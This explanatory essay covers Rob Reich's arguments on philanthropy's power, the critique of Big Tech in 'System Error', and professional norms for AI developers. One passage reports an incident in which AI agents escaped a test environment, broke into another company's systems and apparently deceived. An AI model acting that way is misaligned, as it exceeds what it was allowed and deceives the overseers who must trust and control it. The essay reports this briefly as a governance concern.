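# Rob Reich on the democratic governance of Big Tech and frontier AI labs

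## Who is Rob Reich, and why does he think private generosity can threaten democracy?

Rob Reich is an American political philosopher at Stanford University who asks when a democracy can justify private power over public life. (He is not Robert Reich, the former US labor secretary.) He studied philosophy at Yale, taught sixth grade in Houston, and joined Stanford's faculty in 1998. According to his curriculum vitae (Reich, 2026), he co-directed Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society from 2008 to 2025 and was associate director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) from 2018 to 2023, a post he resumed in 2026. The CV also lists his leave in 2024 and 2025 to advise the US AI Safety Institute, a federal office that tested advanced AI models. In 2021 he and two colleagues published "System Error", a book on the large technology companies.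 By then he had already developed his approach to private power by studying charity, an older and better-liked subject.

In "Just Giving" (2018), Reich asks what attitude a liberal democratic state should take toward a citizen who wants to give money away. He argues that the state should scrutinize donors before thanking them, and he summarized his reasons in an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review at about the time the book appeared.

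### Why a gift is an exercise of power

Reich describes big philanthropy as the attempt to direct private assets toward some public purpose. He considers this a form of power because other people have to live with the results. For example, a foundation that pays for a new kind of school changes the education of children whose parents never voted on the idea. The education critic Diane Ravitch has called Bill Gates the nation's unelected school superintendent. Even if Gates is right about schools, Reich objects that a donor's influence grows with the donor's fortune, when citizens in a democracy are supposed to have an equal opportunity for political influence.

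Reich thinks the state shapes modern giving, so it is misleading to describe a gift as people simply doing what they like with their own money. In *Rob Reich Responds* (2018), a reply to three historians who had reviewed the book, he called philanthropy an "artifact" of the state. The impulse to give is as old as humanity, he wrote, but law and custom decide what form it takes. Athens had its liturgies, a system for getting rich citizens to pay for public needs, and Muslim societies developed the waqf, a religious endowment. For most of the 19th century, an American who wanted to create a grantmaking foundation needed the approval of a democratic body. Congress refused John D. Rockefeller's request for a charter for his. Today a donor needs no such approval, and tax law rewards donors who create foundations.

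That reward began only in 1917, so Carnegie and Rockefeller set up their foundations without it. By 2016, subsidies for charitable gifts cost the federal government more than $50 billion a year in forgone revenue. Reich concludes that donors "are subsidized to exercise a liberty they already possess", and that all taxpayers may therefore ask what they are paying for. He also borrows Immanuel Kant's point that if injustice helped make someone rich, that person's gifts partly return what others should already have had. The book's main argument does not depend on this point, since it applies equally to fortunes that everyone agrees were justly acquired.

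### What a $1,000 gift costs

Reich's main example is the US charitable deduction. A deduction reduces the income on which a person pays tax, so its value depends on the person's tax rate. His essay compares two donors who each give $1,000 to the same food bank in 2017. Annie earns $31,000 and her top tax rate is 15 percent, so the gift saves her $150 in tax and costs her $850. Bill earns $300,000, and Reich puts him in the top bracket at 39 percent, so he saves $390 and pays $610. The richer donor gets more back for the same gift. This is still true if we correct Bill's tax rate, which at $300,000 would have been 33 percent that year, making his cost $670.

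In practice, Annie's position was worse than this. Only taxpayers who itemized, listing their deductions one by one instead of taking a flat "standard" amount, could deduct their gifts, and few renters on modest pay itemize. If Annie took the standard deduction, her gift cost her the full $1,000. The 2017 tax law, in force when the book appeared, raised the standard deduction, which led even more people to take it. The share of taxpayers who itemized fell from 31 percent in 2017 to 10 percent in 2020, according to a later article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

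Congress changed the rules again in 2025, starting with the 2026 tax year. People who do not itemize may deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*. Kraschel and York (2025), in *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, describe new restrictions on itemizers: a floor under their deduction and a limit on its value for the top bracket. According to CASE, an association for fundraisers in education, itemizers may deduct only giving above 0.5 percent of their income, and a donor taxed at 37 percent saves at most 35 cents per dollar deducted.

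The table shows how the $1,000 gift is treated under each set of rules and under the credit Reich would replace them with. The 2026 figures for itemizers apply to those whose other gifts have already reached the floor.

| Donor | 2017 (Reich's example) | 2018 (book published) | 2026 | Reich's 25% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bracket, itemizes | $610 | $630 | $650 | $750 |
| Low bracket, itemizes | $850 | $880 | $880 | $750 |
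| Low bracket, does not itemize | $1,000 | $1,000 | $880 | $750 |

"Low bracket" means 15 percent in 2017 and 12 percent afterwards. In 2026 the 12 percent rate covers single taxpayers with taxable incomes between $12,400 and $50,400, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Because of the floor, someone with an income of $1 million may deduct only gifts beyond the first $5,000, so the $1,000 gift to the food bank costs that person the full $1,000 if it is their only gift that year. If the same person gives $50,000, they deduct $45,000 and save $15,750 in tax, or 31.5 percent of the total.

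So the law has moved some way toward Reich's position. A donor who does not itemize used to get nothing and now gets $120, while a donor in the top tax bracket gets $350. But Reich had considered this change and thought it second-best. In the Stanford essay, he wrote that Congress could simply let non-itemizers deduct their gifts, and objected that richer donors would still get a larger subsidy for the same gift.

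In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Give Everyone the Same Tax Incentive to Donate* (2018), Reich proposes replacing the deduction with a credit for every donor, subtracted directly from the tax bill. For example, a 25 percent credit capped at $1,000 a year would return $250 to anyone who gives $1,000 and reach its cap at $4,000 in donations. He also suggests a variant in which anyone who first gives away 3 percent of their income would receive $1,000 more to pass on to charities of their choice.

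In the Stanford essay, Reich makes the credit nonrefundable, so a person too poor to owe income tax would get nothing from it. This fits poorly with his aim of an equal voice for every citizen. The effect on total giving is also uncertain. Reich suggested that the change could raise giving among ordinary people while doing "little or nothing" to the very rich. The Tax Policy Center reports that research finds the deduction increases overall giving, though by an uncertain amount. By Reich's own count, more than two-thirds of the subsidy goes to the giving of the richest tenth, and his cap would withdraw most of that. If the richest gave less as a result, it is unclear whether small donors would give enough to replace it. Reich could accept somewhat lower total giving, since his case for the credit rests on equal voice.

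### No voters and no customers

Even a fair tax credit would still leave Bill Gates with far more influence than his neighbors, so Reich turns to the private foundation, a tax-favored body through which a donor or family gives money for purposes it chooses. He had begun criticizing foundations five years before the book, in "What Are Foundations For?", the lead essay of a 2013 forum in Boston Review. He opened the essay by quoting the judge Richard Posner, who called the perpetual foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody".

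Reich argues that foundations are less accountable than companies or public officials. A company that makes things nobody wants loses its customers and closes, and an official who spends public money badly can lose the next election. A foundation has no customers or voters, so people who dislike how it spends its money cannot stop it. Its grantees could complain, but they hope for another grant, and Reich jokes about how they flatter foundation officers. By law, a foundation must pay out 5 percent of its assets a year and file a tax form with some basic data, but it need not have a website, publish its strategy or evaluate its results. The founder can fill the board with relatives and trusted associates, and the foundation can serve the founder's wishes forever.

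### The case for foundations anyway

Reich thinks that the lack of accountability he condemns can, under the right rules, be useful to a democracy, so he argues against abolition. For this reason, Davis (2019), in *Wrestling with public morality*, describes him as an author who "argues with himself in public".

Reich's pluralism argument starts from public goods, such as parks or basic science, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they pay. Markets supply too few of them, so the state provides them. But politicians seeking election fund the goods that a majority wants, at about the level the median voter prefers, so avant-garde art and other minority tastes get too little money. Foundations can fund these because they don't need to please a majority, which weakens the government's control over what counts as a public benefit. Reich acknowledges a flaw in this argument, which is that the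 minority tastes that get funded will be those of rich people. He also grants that ordinary donations could achieve much of the same result without foundations.

Reich puts more weight on what he calls discovery. A democracy may agree on a goal, such as better schooling for poor children, without knowing how to reach it. Finding out takes experiments, and many will fail. Elected officials avoid such experiments because voters punish waste, and companies avoid them because investors want quick returns. A foundation with an endowment can wait twenty years for results. When an experiment works, the foundation should hand it over to the public or, as Reich puts it, let it "audition" for a place in the public budget. His model case is Carnegie's libraries. Carnegie paid for the buildings on condition that each town contribute a sum every year, usually 10 percent of the grant, and towns kept paying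 for the libraries after his program ended.

Reich's argument supports foundations only within limits. A small family foundation cannot run experiments of this kind, so he would require a minimum endowment of perhaps $10 million or $50 million. He thinks 100 years is more than enough time for discovery, so foundations need not last forever. He would also like large foundations to have experts or grantees review their strategies, much as scholars have peers review their work.

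### Does the defense succeed?

The Boston Review forum drew more than a dozen responses, and Reich answered nearly all of them in *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*. Some respondents denied that foundations need a special defense. The economist Christopher Coyne compared setting one up to buying a fancy car, since both are free choices about how to spend one's money. Reich replied that this reasoning would mean abolishing the tax relief and charging sales tax on the new foundation. His reply works only against people who want to keep the subsidy, though it seems to answer Coyne completely.

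Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, raised an objection that was harder to answer. In Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, he argued that foundations are accountable in the way that courts are, through their reputations and the threat of legislation. He added that Reich's real target was wealth, since a billionaire who spends directly on politics discloses less than a foundation does, faces fewer limits on lobbying, and enjoys tax breaks too. Reich replied that reputation is a bad check on foundations, because one that fears embarrassment will avoid the risky projects that justify its existence. This is a good reply, but it fits poorly with his original complaint that foundations answer to nobody, since it objects to one of the few pressures they do feel. He did not address Kramer's point about wealth.

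Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist who has since written with Reich, asked in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* why a public that wants pluralism and discovery should pay the rich to provide them. She proposed cutting the tax breaks and using the money for a contest open to anyone, with awards of $10 million or $50 million and winners picked by a jury or a lottery. Reich answered that the government already runs something like this through its science and humanities agencies, and that politicians interfere with them. The Senate had recently voted to defund nearly all political science research at one of them. This is a fair worry about any fund that depends on a yearly vote, though a lottery would resist meddling better than an agency with a director. Reich also argued that foundations do the work more cheaply because they run mainly on private assets. Yet when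 he demanded accountability from foundations, he stressed how much of their money is public. His lead essay told of a junior employee who informed the financier George Soros that about half the money in his foundation was really the public's.

His minimum size for foundations raises a similar problem. Two respondents wanted to cap foundation assets, at $5 billion or $15 billion, to limit the influence of the largest. Reich saw no urgency, because the $3 billion that Gates's foundation gave each year was "puny" beside the $600 billion that Americans spent on public schools. But most school spending goes to salaries and buildings, and a few hundred million dollars of uncommitted money can steer policy in a way that ordinary spending does not. Reich himself acknowledges this kind of influence when he describes Gates as striding the world stage like a head of state.

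In 2013 Reich wrote that he did not know whether foundations actually discover anything. By 2018 he was quoting several insiders who thought foundations timid, and he commented that if they were right, this counted against foundations and their privileges. The historian Benjamin Soskis, one of his reviewers, asked whether Jeff Bezos's spending on space exploration or the Koch brothers' funding of free-market research would pass the test. Reich conceded that his book gave no way to tell. Schmitt, in *Philanthropic Harm*, argued that philanthropy needs a strong public sector to do much good. This matters for discovery because a government cannot take up a foundation's experiment if the public budget has no room for it.

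Reich gives a reason to allow some large, time-limited foundations, provided that they take real risks and pass their successes on. He acknowledges that he has not shown that many foundations do this, so his argument is not a defense of foundations as they exist. His tone has since warmed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes him and Stanford colleagues as writing that big philanthropists could play "a potentially transformative role" in rehabilitating American democracy.

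### Effective altruism

The historian Stanley Katz remembered that Reich, when younger, thought charity could be justified only if it relieved poverty, and wondered whether the philosopher Peter Singer had influenced him. Reich agreed that he had changed his mind. He wrote in his reply that he used to apply the ideal of equality to where the money ends up, and now also applies it to who gets a say in where it goes. The change took him away from effective altruism, a movement Singer helped inspire, which uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good.

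He knew the movement from the inside, having sat on the board of GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve, from 2013 to 2018. He was there when GiveWell gave rise to Open Philanthropy, later a leading funder of AI safety research. Midway through that term he joined another Boston Review forum. HistPhil's *In The Boston Review* (2015) describes Singer's opening essay, which praised a former student for choosing Wall Street over a university career because he could then give more to the poor. Reich's response was titled "Does Effective Altruism Have a Politics?"

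Four others in the forum, including the economists Angus Deaton and Daron Acemoglu, also raised politics, complaining that effective altruists neglect the large-scale reforms that would treat the causes of poverty. In a passage of his reply that Kuhn quotes in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, Singer granted that nobody can assess such reforms with randomized trials. An effective altruist can meet this objection fairly easily by adding political reform to the list of things worth funding and estimating its value as well as possible. "Just Giving" raises a different problem. Even if the donor on Wall Street picks the best cause in the world, his salary gives him a larger say than other citizens have over what happens to strangers, and estimating the cause's value more accurately doesn't change that.

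Ten years later, Reich criticized how the effective altruism movement had handled politics. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a March 2025 talk at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization in Berkeley, Reich (2025) described a "love-hate relationship" with effective altruists and called them "not especially politically savvy". He also complained of their hubris, saying that they talk a good deal about epistemic humility, meaning caution about how much one knows, but in his experience seldom practice it.

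He nevertheless credited people in AI safety with one political success. Around 2014 to 2016, he said, the people worried about advanced AI were mostly effective altruists and those working on projects that Open Philanthropy funded. They spoke of "existential risk", the risk of human extinction, which meant little to officials. So people in the field began to speak of "catastrophic risk" and built demonstrations of how an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. National-security officials who knew almost nothing about AI could grasp that at once. "And it worked", Reich said. As a result, government attention stayed on weapons and cyberattacks. A questioner pointed out that a security framing may serve other concerns badly, such as users' privacy. Reich insisted that he was describing the change, not endorsing it. He could not name anyone who had planned it, so his account is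 best read as a well-placed observer's impression.

This story fits Reich's discovery argument fairly well, though he did not connect it to "Just Giving". Private donors paid for work on a distant danger that neither voters nor companies then cared about, and a government later took up part of that work. The fit is imperfect because Reich had said in 2013 that foundation-backed ideas should win over "citizens and public officials", while the demonstrations he described in Berkeley were for the officials.

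## What does "System Error" say went wrong with Big Tech, and what would it change?

Reich and two Stanford colleagues, Sahami and Weinstein, argue in *System Error* (2021) that a handful of companies choose between values such as privacy and safety on behalf of billions of people. They think citizens should make more of those choices themselves, through democratic government. Reich had made a similar argument about philanthropy three years earlier in *Just Giving*, where he treated a rich person's gift as power that other people have to live with.

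*System Error* grew out of a course that Reich taught with Mehran Sahami, a computer scientist who worked at Google in its start-up days, and Jeremy Weinstein, a political scientist who served in the Obama administration. In College Board's *Patching the Technology of Democracy*, Weinstein recalls that in 2016 the three began looking for a way to counter "tech utopianism" at Stanford. Their course, "Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change", took about 300 students a year, and they ran an evening version for working technologists. Weinstein noticed that computer science majors struggled with questions that have no right answer.

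In 2021 Reich also edited "Digital Technology and Democratic Theory" with Lucy Bernholz and Hélène Landemore. In this academic volume, philosophers, social scientists and engineers discuss what digital technology means for the theory and practice of democracy.

### How a target becomes a harm

To optimize something, an engineer first picks a quantity to maximize or minimize, which ranks every possible solution from best to worst. The engineer then identifies the resources and limits, finds the best solution within them, and revises it as new data arrive. Farrell and Weyl (2021) describe these steps in *Can Big Tech Serve Democracy?*, a review for Boston Review, and credit them with real achievements, including Google's search engine. The method works for any goal that can be expressed as a number. In The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*, Phil Tinline traces its modern form to George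 Dantzig, who worked on planning problems for the US Air Force in 1947. Dantzig recalled that he only had to rename the rows and columns to turn a military problem into an industrial one.

Reich and his coauthors think engineers learn this method without learning to question the goal. In an excerpt in Time, they write that computer science courses often define the task as finding the best solution to an already specified problem. Their comic example is Soylent, a meal-replacement powder whose inventor thought that shopping, cooking and washing up were inefficient. Soylent supplies nutrients cheaply and quickly but leaves out the pleasure and company of a meal. Anyone who dislikes it can eat something else, so Reich and his coauthors worry more about products that people cannot easily avoid.

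Facebook is one of these. Its stated mission was to bring the world closer together. Nobody can measure closeness, so the company tried to increase its number of users instead. In a 2016 memo, the executive Andrew Bosworth wrote that anything that connects more people more often is "de facto good". By that standard, a feature that exposes private information or spreads hate speech is a success if it brings in users. Facebook also tuned its feed to hold people's attention so that it could sell advertising. Farrell and Weyl connect the company's products to the persecution of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar and to political division in the United States.

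Two parts of this account are weaker than the rest. When BuzzFeed News published the memo in 2018, Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate and had not agreed with it even when he wrote it. Farrell and Weyl acknowledge that researchers disagree about what the feed does. Some find that it drew people toward radical content, while others think it mainly helped angry people find falsehoods they already wanted to share.

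Venture capital speeds the process up because investors reward start-ups for growing fast. *System Error* tells the story of Joshua Browder, a Stanford student who built a chatbot to contest his parking tickets. According to Rose's Wall Street Journal review, *After the Disruption* (2021), Browder admitted that he "probably deserved" the tickets, and his company, DoNotPay, went on to raise nearly $28 million. The book objects that parking tickets keep fire hydrants clear and help pay for city services.

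The Washington Free Beacon's *Reboot Required* replies that DoNotPay is an odd target for a book about concentrated power, because it helps ordinary citizens deal with an opaque bureaucracy. This seems right, since the chatbot relied on grounds that cities already accepted for cancelling tickets, and a city that loses too many appeals can change its rules. The Federal Trade Commission did act against DoNotPay in 2024, but that was because the company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one.

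The argument is stronger for companies that are already huge. In Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021), Reich calls Mark Zuckerberg the "unelected governor" of what more than 3 billion people may say on Facebook, which recalls Ravitch's description of Bill Gates. Facebook's defenders answer that users chose to join and can leave, which Reich compares to telling someone who complains about potholes to stop driving.

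### The race between disruption and democracy

The last part of the diagnosis in *System Error* is a "race between disruption and democracy", in which companies change society faster than lawmakers can respond. In a talk summarized in the Computer History Museum's *Rebooting Big Tech* (2021), Weinstein traced the race back 150 years, to the telegraph and telephone. In his account, a new industry produces extraordinary inventions, and then one company comes to dominate it, partly because the infrastructure is so expensive to build. The company uses its wealth to influence politicians. Government eventually regulates, but its rules go out of date as the technology changes, and they stay that way until the public mood shifts enough for lawmakers to try again.

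Weinstein therefore blames politicians as well as Zuckerberg. He says they gave technology companies a 25-year "regulatory oasis" and let the government's own technical expertise decay, which left officials dependent on industry lobbyists for explanations. (By 2025, Reich had come to think that some delay by democratic governments is desirable.)

Some people in Silicon Valley would rather do without democracy. The Time excerpt describes a private dinner at which founders, investors and researchers discussed creating a new state to speed up science. When Reich asked whether it would be a democracy, he was told that it needed a benevolent technocrat because "Democracy is too slow, and it holds science back."

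Reich thinks this misunderstands what democracy is for. Citizens disagree about how to live, and he sees democracy as a fair way to settle those disagreements and reopen them later, not as a way to maximize anything. An engineer can explain how much privacy a design gives up for a gain in safety, but that knowledge does not entitle the engineer to decide whether the trade is worth it. Weinstein adds that democratic procedures give everyone a voice and let voters remove the people in charge, and Facebook's users have neither power.

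An example Reich gave in 2021 supports his argument well. Apple had just announced that it would scan photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service for images of child sexual abuse, and he read this as a sign that its executives had given more weight to children's safety. Apple dropped the plan in 2022 after privacy advocates protested. It had weighed privacy against safety twice and reached opposite conclusions, and no legislature had voted on either decision.

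"System Error" has a harder case to make on free expression. According to the Free Beacon, it proposes laws against online mobs that attack journalists, and measures to slow the spread of posts that fail a fact-check. The reviewer objects that policing speech in the United States is mostly not the government's job. Reich's argument that one man should not set the rules of speech for billions does not show that a majority of voters should. The law has also moved against him. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show in its feed, so American lawmakers have limited power to overrule those choices.

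### What the authors would change

"System Error" begins with the people who write the software. In an interview with Nonprofit Quarterly, Weinstein said technologists need an ethic of responsibility like the one doctors developed over generations. Reich later built on this idea to argue for a code of conduct in AI. He thinks a single compulsory ethics course is not enough. He and his coauthors have worked with colleagues at Harvard and MIT on Embedded EthiCS, a project that brings ethical problems into ordinary computer science classes.

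Reich and Sahami want companies to consider ethics while they design a product. Reich thinks appointing a chief ethics officer is a mistake, because a company cannot hand ethics over to one group. Sahami wants companies to look for harms before they release a product, keep studying its effects afterwards, and abandon it if they cannot fix it.

In 2014 Amazon began building a tool to screen job applicants, using the résumés of past applicants and the record of whom it had hired. The model learned to give higher scores to applicants who resembled earlier hires, and it marked down résumés that mentioned "women's" teams or certain women's colleges. Amazon's engineers tried but failed to remove all of the bias, and ended the project. Sahami worries about employers who never notice such a bias.

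Most of the authors' proposals are for government:

- a comprehensive federal privacy law, like those in Europe and California;
- independent audits of algorithms that make important decisions about people, and a way for those people to challenge the result;
- antitrust action against the largest companies;
- tax rules that favor hiring workers over buying machines to replace them;
- more technical experts in Congress, federal agencies and the civil service;
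- trials of new technologies by states and cities before they spread everywhere.

Reich and Sahami do not fully agree about antitrust. Reich lists it among the ways to check the companies' power, but Sahami, speaking at the Computer History Museum, opposed breaking them up. He argued that splitting Facebook would leave several smaller companies, each less able to deal with misinformation. He preferred closer government scrutiny and said that Microsoft had changed its behavior when it faced an antitrust suit.

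### What governments have done since

A House committee approved a federal privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it, and a second attempt failed in 2024. About twenty states have passed their own privacy laws, though some of these favor the industry. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the bill that became Virginia's law.

New York City requires audits of hiring tools like the one Amazon abandoned. Since July 2023, employers there who use software to screen applicants have had to have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, and to publish a summary. In 2024 a team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University looked at 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking it. The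 European Union's Digital Services Act, which is broader, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, including risks to elections, and to pay outside auditors to check their compliance every year.

Congress has done the opposite on taxes. The 2025 law that changed the charitable deduction also permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, which makes machines cheaper relative to workers.

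On antitrust, the courts have so far been closer to Sahami's view. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, but in 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Another judge rejected the government's case for making Meta, Facebook's parent company, sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

The federal government's record on technical expertise is mixed. Reich advised the US AI Safety Institute, the kind of technically skilled office that "System Error" calls for. But in 2025 the government closed 18F, a team of technologists who built software for other agencies.

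### Is optimization to blame?

Earlier critics had mostly blamed the way technology companies make money. Shoshana Zuboff, for example, argued in "The Age of Surveillance Capitalism" that they profit by collecting data on people and manipulating their behavior. Farrell and Weyl think "System Error" goes deeper, because the mathematics of optimization is what makes that business possible. (They were not complete outsiders: Reich sits on Boston Review's board, according to Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich*, and Farrell contributed to "Digital Technology and Democratic Theory".)

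Some examples from Reich and his co-authors suggest a financial motive. Sahami says that YouTube maximizes the time people spend watching because this sells more advertising. A YouTube engineer with a broader education might see the harm to children, but the company would still earn more from longer viewing. Rose mentions that data researchers at Facebook saw problems that the growth figures left out, including toxic content and Instagram's effect on teenage girls, but could not get the company to deal with them.

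The book also uses the example of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car. According to Stanford Magazine's *Book Review* (2022), the Ford executive Lee Iacocca demanded a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000. Ford bypassed safety checks to meet the target, and the car tended to catch fire when hit from behind. Ford then calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a repair. The law professor Gary Schwartz disputed this account of the calculation in 1991, arguing that it was about a different hazard and that Ford had prepared it for regulators. Even if he is right, the Pinto suggests that a company doesn't need Silicon Valley's habits of mind to pursue a bad target.

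Weinstein's partial answer is that the book describes a whole system of incentives and is "not a takedown of Facebook". On this reading, the optimization mindset explains why companies overlook harms they do not measure, and the business model explains why they carry on after someone points the harms out. This is more plausible than blaming engineers' training alone, but it means better training will achieve little while the incentives stay the same.

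The Free Beacon objects instead that regulators can optimize just as mindlessly. It cites Lorena Gonzalez, a California legislator the book presents favorably. She pushed to reclassify drivers for Uber and Lyft and, the reviewer says, cheered when 200 workers lost jobs she considered bad. Tinline's essay gives a clearer example. Under China's "zero Covid" policy, officials pursued a numerical target by sealing sick people in their homes. Reich could reply that voters in a democracy can remove officials who do this. But he also wants more experts in government, who will need targets of their own.

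### Do the remedies match the diagnosis?

Reviewers generally liked the diagnosis better than the remedies. Swisher (2021), in *What went wrong with Big Tech*, a New York Times review, complained of a "laundry list" of problems followed by one short chapter of solutions. Rose found most of the fixes too "high-minded and general" to tell whether they would work. The criticism applies particularly well to venture capital. *System Error* blames investors for rewarding reckless growth, but in the Nonprofit Quarterly interview Weinstein mainly asked them to recognize that the industry needs public trust to prosper.

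The privacy and audit proposals are specific enough, but they would be hard to pass. Reboot's *system error*, a review in a newsletter for young technologists, agreed with the book's policies but argued that it underestimated how hard companies would fight them. When Australia proposed new rules in 2021, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, Facebook removed Australian news pages, and the companies got the law weakened. Farrell and Weyl thought the book's larger reforms were practically impossible in the United States in 2021, when the country's divisions had just led to the attack on the Capitol.

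At the Computer History Museum, Weinstein suggested starting with privacy, high-stakes algorithms and the effects of AI on jobs, where agreement already existed. Early successes would show that government could still control the industry. The plan was reasonable, but the 2022 privacy bill failed despite almost unanimous support in committee.

Farrell and Weyl would start with a political movement. Their model is Taiwan, where student protesters occupied the legislature for 24 days in 2014 over a trade deal with China. The government backed down and brought in Audrey Tang, a programmer who had helped the protesters, as an adviser. Tang later became digital minister and expanded online platforms on which citizens debate new laws. "System Error" also treats Tang as a hero, but the Taiwanese reforms it praises came after half a million people rallied.

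## Can AI developers and their companies be trusted to govern themselves?

Reich thinks AI developers cannot govern themselves without the law, but that governments need the developers' help to regulate AI well. In a June 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, he said that AI was advancing far ahead of public policy, which made professional norms more important. These are shared expectations of responsible conduct, and people who breach them lose standing, publications or work. He worries that AI has very few such norms.

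### Why a watermark needs more than a law

Reich prefers the phrase "AI governance" to "AI ethics" or "AI policy" because it covers two connected kinds of work. Governments make binding law and regulation, while the profession develops its own standards, norms and responsibilities.

His example is digital watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated text or images so that software can recognize them. A legislature could easily require watermarks, but lawmakers lack the expertise to design them, and Reich doesn't think writing technical standards is their job. Unless people in the field supply a workable standard, nobody can enforce the law. The European Union's AI Act divides the work in roughly this way. It requires companies to mark AI output so that machines can detect it, and refers to the state of the art and technical standards for the method.

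Expertise is not enough either. In a Guardian article in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, Reich worried that students would hand in AI-written essays that teachers could not detect, and thought technology companies could help if they had the will. OpenAI developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the company had held it back, partly because nearly a third of users surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product didn't. A law requiring rivals to use watermarks too would have removed much of the worry about losing users.

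### The gene-editing comparison

Reich calls AI an "immature discipline" and admits that he means this partly as an insult. Universities began to organize computer science as a field in the 1950s, and its graduates became powerful only in the 2000s. Medicine and law have had much longer to develop professional norms. In the 2022 interview, he compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager" who has just discovered their powers. Hospitals have ethics committees, and someone who invents a drug cannot test it on people without approval, but AI developers can usually train and release a model without asking anyone.

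He finds the same immaturity in safety testing. In 2025 he complained that each company made up its own version of "red teaming", the practice of trying to provoke a model into bad behavior, and posted the results on its website. In September 2026 he took part in a panel on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, he was most worried by the agents' apparent deception and the lack of a mature science to explain how frontier models behave.

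Reich's model of a mature profession is biomedical research. He often tells the story of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for her work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. At first she saw only benefits, such as better crops and treatments for genetic disease. Then she dreamed that Hitler had come to ask her about the tool. She gathered other leading researchers, and in 2015 they publicly urged scientists not to use CRISPR to make genetically altered babies until society had discussed the risks. Reich describes this as a voluntary moratorium.

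In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who had done postdoctoral work at Stanford, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. By Reich's account, conferences refused to let him speak, journals would not publish him, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich then challenges his audiences to name an AI developer who broke no law but violated a norm of the field and suffered professionally for it. In March 2025 he said he was still waiting for an answer.

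### Does the comparison hold?

Reich simplifies the story. He Jiankui spoke at a scientific summit in Hong Kong days after the news broke, and returned to research after his release in 2022. Several American scientists, some at Stanford, had known about his plans and did not make them public. The profession's norm therefore helped to punish He but did not protect the twins. Reich said in 2025 that China had imprisoned He for "separate reasons", but the court convicted him of practicing medicine illegally in these same experiments, so the case is a better example of law and norms working together than of norms working alone.

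Reich's challenge also has partial answers. In 2022 he imagined a model that predicts from a face whether someone will commit a crime, and guessed that a researcher who built it would face no penalty. Two years earlier, a group at Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania had announced such software. More than 2,000 researchers and others signed a letter of protest, and the publisher Springer Nature said it would not publish the work.

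Reich helped organize another protest in June 2022, when he and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang wrote a statement condemning Yannic Kilcher, who had trained a model on a message board notorious for racism and let it post there thousands of times. Hundreds of people in AI signed, but Kilcher kept his large YouTube audience and went on working in the field. AI researchers evidently have some norms and sometimes act on them, but Reich is right that the penalties are light compared with what happened to He Jiankui.

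A bigger problem is that AI developers have different employers and incentives from doctors. In "Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI" (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe those patients a duty, while AI developers have no such common aim and work for companies that answer to shareholders. He added that AI lacks medicine's long professional history, its tested methods for turning principles into practice, and its legal means of holding people to account. Reich agrees with much of this, and said in 2022 that one cannot simply export medical norms to AI. But if Mittelstadt is right, AI's norms won't reach medicine's standard through time alone.

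Secrecy also makes norms harder to enforce. Biologists need journals and conferences to build a career, so exclusion from them hurts. But much of the most important AI work now happens inside companies, which can pay and promote people whether or not they publish. According to Stanford HAI (2024), industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities 15, although universities had led until 2014. Outsiders who test the companies' models also take a risk. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged such testing.

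A questioner at Reich's 2025 talk pointed out that no professional body can stop an unknown person from building a billion-dollar AI start-up with no regard for safety, and feared that China and the democracies would develop rival norms. Reich did not address the first point. He admitted that he had nothing new to offer on the second beyond continuing scientific exchange outside government.

Money probably explains why nobody has repeated Doudna's success in AI. Reich had said prominent scientists must speak out, and in March 2023 many did. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and thousands of others asked labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. No leading lab announced a pause. Most biologists in 2015 gave up very little by not editing embryos, whereas a lab that pauses may lose customers to a competitor.

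*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Their appeal to the government, rather than to fellow developers to hold back voluntarily as Doudna's group had asked of scientists, suggests that they did not expect the profession to manage the pace of development alone.

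### Codes, reviews and conferences

In 2022 Reich suggested what a code of conduct for AI might contain. Developers would study how a model could harm marginalized groups before releasing it, get consent before collecting personal data from the internet, and accept limits on facial recognition in public places.

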